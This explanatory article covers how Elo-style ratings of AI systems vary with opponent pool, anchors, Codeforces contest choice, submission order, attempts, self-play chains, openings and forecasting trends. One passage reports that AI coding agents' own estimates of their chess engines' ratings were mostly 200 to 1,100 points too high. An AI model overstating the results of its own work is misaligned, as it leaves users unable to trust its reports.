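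This coverage is an average over models like those used to set the intervals, so it may fail for a new family of models or a different mix of prompts, and it isn't guaranteed to hold separately for strong and weak models. Even the best judge's typical interval spans 74 points, more than twice the 34 points that separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's list in November 2026. A judge model can therefore place a new system roughly on the human scale, but its estimates are too imprecise to show which of the leading models people prefer.

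## Why can one system receive ratings hundreds of points apart?

A rating depends on the pool of players, the match conditions and the anchor, a player whose fixed rating sets the level of all the others. Changing any of these can move a rating by hundreds of points even if the system stays the same. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated one saved version of a chess program at 2,331 points with 64 searches per move and at 2,710 with 400.

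In the first test, the program scored 31% in 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at a setting with an assumed rating of 2,470. A 31% score implies a rating 139 points below the opponent's, or 2,331. In the second test, the program scored 51.5% against a stronger setting with an assumed rating of 2,700, which implies a rating of 2,710. The extra search clearly made the program stronger, but the size of the gain depends on the ratings assumed for the two Stockfish settings. If the settings were really 180 points apart instead of 230, the gain would be 329 points instead of 379.

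### Two lists with different zero points

The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so the people who run different lists choose different starting levels. HoldemAgentBench starts its poker agents at 1500 points, while *Impartial Games* (2022) started its programs for the game of Nim at 1000. If two systems were each rated 1500, one on each list, we could not tell from those ratings which was stronger, even if both lists covered the same game.

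A model that appears on two rating lists can be used to put them on the same scale. Suppose model A has 1500 points on the first list, model C has 1500 on the second, and model B has 1300 on the first and 1450 on the second. Adding 150 points to every rating on the first list makes B's two ratings equal and puts A at 1650, 150 points above C.

Separate scales can also form on one site. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) notes that the chess site Lichess gives each player a separate rating for each time format. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) found that its largest chess model received a much higher Lichess rating when it played only humans than when it played mostly other programs. People rarely play programs on Lichess, so few games connect the two groups' ratings.

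Adding or removing players can also change the rating gaps between the others if the results aren't additive, as when a copy of one player joins a cycle. In preliminary experiments, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the ratings of unchanged game-playing agents could vary significantly depending on which other agents were in the pool. It advises against comparing Elo ratings between papers.

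### How a contest rank becomes a rating

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates the people who enter. Its rules restrict AI in live contests, so researchers test language models on past ones and estimate where they would have finished. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, convert that rank into a rating as follows:

1. Score the model's solutions by the contest's rules and find its rank, m, among the n human contestants.
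2. Take each contestant's rating, r_i, from Codeforces.
3. Find the rating r that solves m = Σ 1/(1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400)), where the sum covers all n people.

Each term is the chance that one person finishes ahead of the model, so the sum is the expected number of people ahead of it. In a contest with 100 people rated 1200, 100 rated 1600 and 100 rated 2000, a model that finishes 100th gets a rating of about 1814, and one that finishes 50th gets about 2053.

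Researchers then average these single-contest estimates over several contests. *Solvita* (2026) uses the same approach and notes that the result isn't an official Codeforces rating, because the site updates those after each contest.

### Submission order, contest division and repeated runs

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much these ratings depend on details that published results often omit. They assembled 37 contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems. Codeforces keeps its full tests secret, so they used language models to write more, for a total of 13,691 test cases. They tested DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini.

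Each experiment used eight of the contests, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions. Division 1 is the hardest and Division 4 the easiest.

| What changed | Largest difference for one model |
|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 points in one contest |
| Contest division | 1,122 points between two-contest averages |
| Repeated run | 349 points between eight-contest averages |

**Submission order** matters because Codeforces penalises failed attempts before a correct one. If a model produces two wrong programs and a right one, submitting the right one first avoids the penalty. Zheng and colleagues compared this best order with the worst, in which every failure comes first. The 394-point difference was for Qwen3, and typical differences were much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three solutions per problem and 70 with nine. This effect is separate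 from the order dependence of online updates, because each contest here is calculated separately.

The largest gap was between **contest divisions**. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 points in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122. But each average covers only two contests, and Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. With that much variation, if five models were each compared across four divisions, the largest gap between any one model's averages would be roughly 650 to 1,100 points by chance alone. The 1,122-point gap is therefore poor evidence of how much the division itself matters.

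*CodeElo* has better evidence. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 1,197 points in eight contests that combined Divisions 1 and 2, and 1,906 in ten Division 3 contests. That 709-point difference is at least three times its standard error. o1-mini rated higher in the easier contests, whereas DeepSeek v3.1 did worst in the easiest division, so no fixed adjustment for division would work for every model.

**Repeated runs** of the same eight contests gave MiniMax-M2 average ratings of 1,832, 1,503 and 1,483. Kimi K2's three averages were within 29 points of one another. The largest change in a single contest was 1,348 points, when DeepSeek v3.1 solved one Division 1 problem in one run and none in another.

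### Is Elo's formula to blame?

The differences begin with the order of submissions, the choice of contests and the randomness of the models' answers. Elo's formula then determines how many points each change in rank is worth. In the example with 300 people, moving from second place to first adds about 120 points, while each place between 100th and 50th adds about 5 on average. A model that finishes behind everyone has no finite rating, because the sum can never exceed the number of people.

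The division effect may also arise because a model is better than its human rivals at standard problems and worse at problems that need an original idea, so its rating depends on the mix of problems. The Elo formula assumes that one number fully describes a model's strength against people. If that were true, every division would give the same rating apart from chance.

The tests that Zheng and colleagues used could also add errors. Models wrote the extra test cases and the programs that check solutions to problems with several valid answers. If the tests miss a bug, the tested model's rating will be too high.

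### DeepSeek-R1's 2,029 and 1,530

Zheng and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as their main example of unreliable comparisons. Its developer first reported a Codeforces rating of 2,029 and later gave 1,530 for the same version. If two players had these ratings on the same scale, the higher-rated player would have an expected score of 95% against the other.

The two tests used different contests. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the rating of 2,029 came from ten Division 2 contests. The 1,530 appears in a row labelled "Codeforces-Div1" in the documentation for the model's successor, which is reproduced in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. Division 1 is harder, which is the most obvious explanation for the lower rating, although other details of the test may have changed too.

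*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) used another method to rate DeepSeek-R1. It allows one attempt at each problem and treats the problem as an opponent. A person whose rating equals the problem's has a 50% chance of solving it. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1,055 and 1,522, depending on the type of contest. It scored higher in Division 1 (1,319) than in Division 2 (1,191), the opposite order from its developer's two results.

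The number of attempts allowed per problem can affect a rating as much as the choice of contests. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini at medium effort had 1,793 points with one attempt per problem and 2,334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal in which it could run its programs. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes most of the remaining gap to terminal access. It also estimates that assuming a model can type instantly adds 200 to 300 points to its rating.

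Later reports still use different rules:

- *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), from OpenAI, simulated 12 contests and counted up to ten submissions per problem.
- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 40 contests from Divisions 1 and 2, with up to eight submissions.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 14 Division 1 contests, with ten submissions in random order, and averaged over all possible selections and orders.

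*DeepSeek-V4* averages over submission orders, so its ratings don't depend on the luck of a particular order. They still aren't directly comparable with the other two, because the contests and the number of attempts differ.

### Programs rated against their relatives

Developers often train game-playing programs by self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. The program's earlier versions are then the most convenient opponents for rating it.

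DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, reached 5,185 points on a scale based mainly on games between AlphaGo versions. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, had 4,858, so AlphaGo Zero was expected to score 87% against it. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games in a separate match, close to the prediction. The ratings are weaker evidence about how it would do against unrelated opponents. In *AlphaGo second paper released*, forum user pookpooi quotes project lead David Silver as saying that self-play made AlphaGo "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself".

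Very one-sided matches also leave the size of the rating gap uncertain. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A perfect score in 100 games shows only that the lead is probably at least 600 points. A more precise estimate requires games against players of intermediate strength.

Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, shows how high ratings can rise when they are based only on games between related programs. A user in the forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?* asked why its website listed it at about 15,000 points when AlphaGo Zero had only about 5,000. On a single Elo scale, that 10,000-point gap would mean odds of 10²⁵ to 1 in Leela Zero's favour. Other users replied that the two scales weren't comparable and that self-play had inflated Leela Zero's rating.

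*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that the Leela Zero project rated each new version only against the previous best one. Luck can cause part of the rating inflation in such a system. Suppose a project adopts a new version if it wins at least 55% of 400 games against the current one. A version that is no stronger will pass about 2.6% of the time. If the project tests 100 such versions, two or three will pass, and together they will add about 100 points to the rating without any improvement in play.

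Random error also accumulates over a long chain of comparisons. With 400 games between evenly matched opponents at each step, each estimated rating gap has a standard error of 17 points. After 100 steps, the total gap has a standard error of about 170 points.

Tests against fixed opponents and much older versions confirmed that Leela Zero did become stronger. The SAI researchers trained their own program on a smaller board and rated it against a fixed panel of opponents. These ratings agreed well with those from a full round robin and took less time to compute. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) likewise favors a final tournament between separately trained programs over ratings recorded during training, because of what it calls self-play bias.

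*ShuttleArena* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated badminton. It compares two branches of training by having saved versions from both play the same fixed opponents. This puts the branches on one scale, but a player can still do well against those opponents and badly against a style none of them uses.

### Time limits, openings and draws

A game program's rating describes the program together with its computer and its thinking time. AlphaGo Zero's neural network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, 2,130 points below the full program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimated that one KataGo network gained about 1,762 points from 512 simulated continuations per move. This estimate comes from games between related networks, so the gain against people could differ.

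A rating list for chess engines has to keep the time limit and hardware constant. The order of two engines may still change at a different time limit if one makes better use of extra time.

Engines tend to repeat their games if they always start from the same position, so testers usually choose a set of openings. In paired openings, each engine plays both sides of the same position, so neither benefits from getting the better side more often. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* used 50 such pairs for each rating.

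The choice of openings also affects the number of draws. Suppose the stronger engine wins four games for every one it loses:

| Openings | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8 | 90 | 2 | 53% | 21 points |
| Sharp | 40 | 50 | 10 | 65% | 108 points |

The engines look nearly equal on the first list, where the lead is 21 points, but the second shows a clear leader, 108 points ahead. Both lists are correct for their own openings, but the two leads can't be compared. More thinking time can also narrow the gap, as quieter openings do, if it helps the weaker engine avoid losing.

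Some openings favour particular programs. Wu (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, describes a complicated corner sequence in Go that may appear in as many as 30% of the games between some pairs of programs, one of which consistently misjudges it. If the other program wins 90% of those games and half of the rest, it scores 62% overall, which makes it look 85 points stronger. Much of that lead could disappear against a program without the same weakness.

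### Inflation and deflation

Inflation is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in strength, and deflation is the opposite. Both can happen under Elo's rule even when the two players have the same K, so that the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up.

Suppose 100 established players average 1500 points and a newcomer joins with 1500. The newcomer improves and reaches 1700, taking 200 points from the others. Their average falls to 1498, although they play as well as before. A weak newcomer who fell to 1300 and then quit would instead leave the others with 200 extra points and an average of 1502. Over thousands of newcomers, these small changes can shift the whole scale.

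Batch fits can drift for a different reason. Suppose a leaderboard always sets the average rating to 1000 and rates three models 1100, 1000 and 900. Then a new model joins, 400 points better than the best of them. To keep the average at 1000, the leaderboard must lower the three old models by 125 points each. No prediction about them has changed, but a graph of their ratings would show a sudden decline. Holding the rating of one unchanged model constant avoids this.

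An anchor can't correct for changes in the task. *LiveCodeBench Pro* followed three models through successive Codeforces contests and found that their ratings fell sharply in the newer ones. A high-effort version of o4-mini dropped from above 2,300 points to around 1,900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600. The paper suggests that contest organisers had begun to choose problems that are difficult for language models, to make cheating harder. A shift in the style of contests could also have contributed. The models did rank lower against people on the new problems, but they had not necessarily become worse at the old ones.

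### Forecasts from rating trends

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) found that the Arena ratings of leading models rose in roughly a straight line with their release date, and also with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them. Its line for release dates is:

rating = 159.42 × year − 321,514.88

An increase of 159 points a year means a leading model should score about 71% against one from a year earlier. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the line gives 1,406 points. Two versions of GPT-5 received 1,430 and 1,442, so the forecast was 24 to 36 points too low.

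On 22 November 2026, the same line was at about 1,612 points, but the leader of Arena's text list had 1,527. The forecast had gone from slightly too low to about 85 points too high.

This could mean progress on Arena slowed, but the scale also changed. Arena made style control the default in May 2025 and began counting votes from converted one-model conversations in May 2026. Either change could alter the gaps between models. Leading models may also have become harder to tell apart on the prompts people type, even if they kept improving on harder tasks.

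Even a shift in the zero point can spoil such a forecast. If Arena lowered every rating by 40 points, new models would appear three months behind the old trend line. The shift would also affect a line fitted to training compute. Forecasting the gap between new models and one fixed older model avoids this problem as long as the older model keeps receiving votes, but it doesn't correct for changes in prompts and voters.

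### Making two scales comparable

You can line up the zero points of two lists with one shared model, but you need a second to check the spacing. In the earlier example, model B had 1300 points on one list and 1450 on the other, so matching its ratings meant adding 150 to the first list. Suppose another shared model, D, has 1600 on the first and 1660 on the second. Matching D's ratings would mean adding only 60. B and D are 300 points apart on one list and 210 on the other, so no constant can make the lists agree. If the difference is larger than the margins of error, the lists probably measure different things.

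*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) shows how much the choice of anchors matters. AI agents wrote 34 chess engines, 15 of which came with a program for estimating the engine's own rating. Eleven of the 15 estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high, and the other four were within 150 points of an outside measurement. The most reliable method was to play at least 100 games against each of several strength settings of Stockfish.

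How closely an estimate agrees with an engine's rating can depend on which rating it is compared with. One engine's estimate was within a point of its outside rating of 1499 ± 171, but a later Bradley–Terry fit to the combined results put the engine at 1315 ± 83.

For Codeforces ratings, Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the contests and the order of submissions fixed, and running each model several times. Quan and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of a model's rating to about 50 points by averaging over 54 contests. If two models take separate sets of 54 contests, the difference between their ratings still has a 95% margin of error of about 140 points. Giving both models the same contests should reduce that margin, because an unusually hard contest then affects both.
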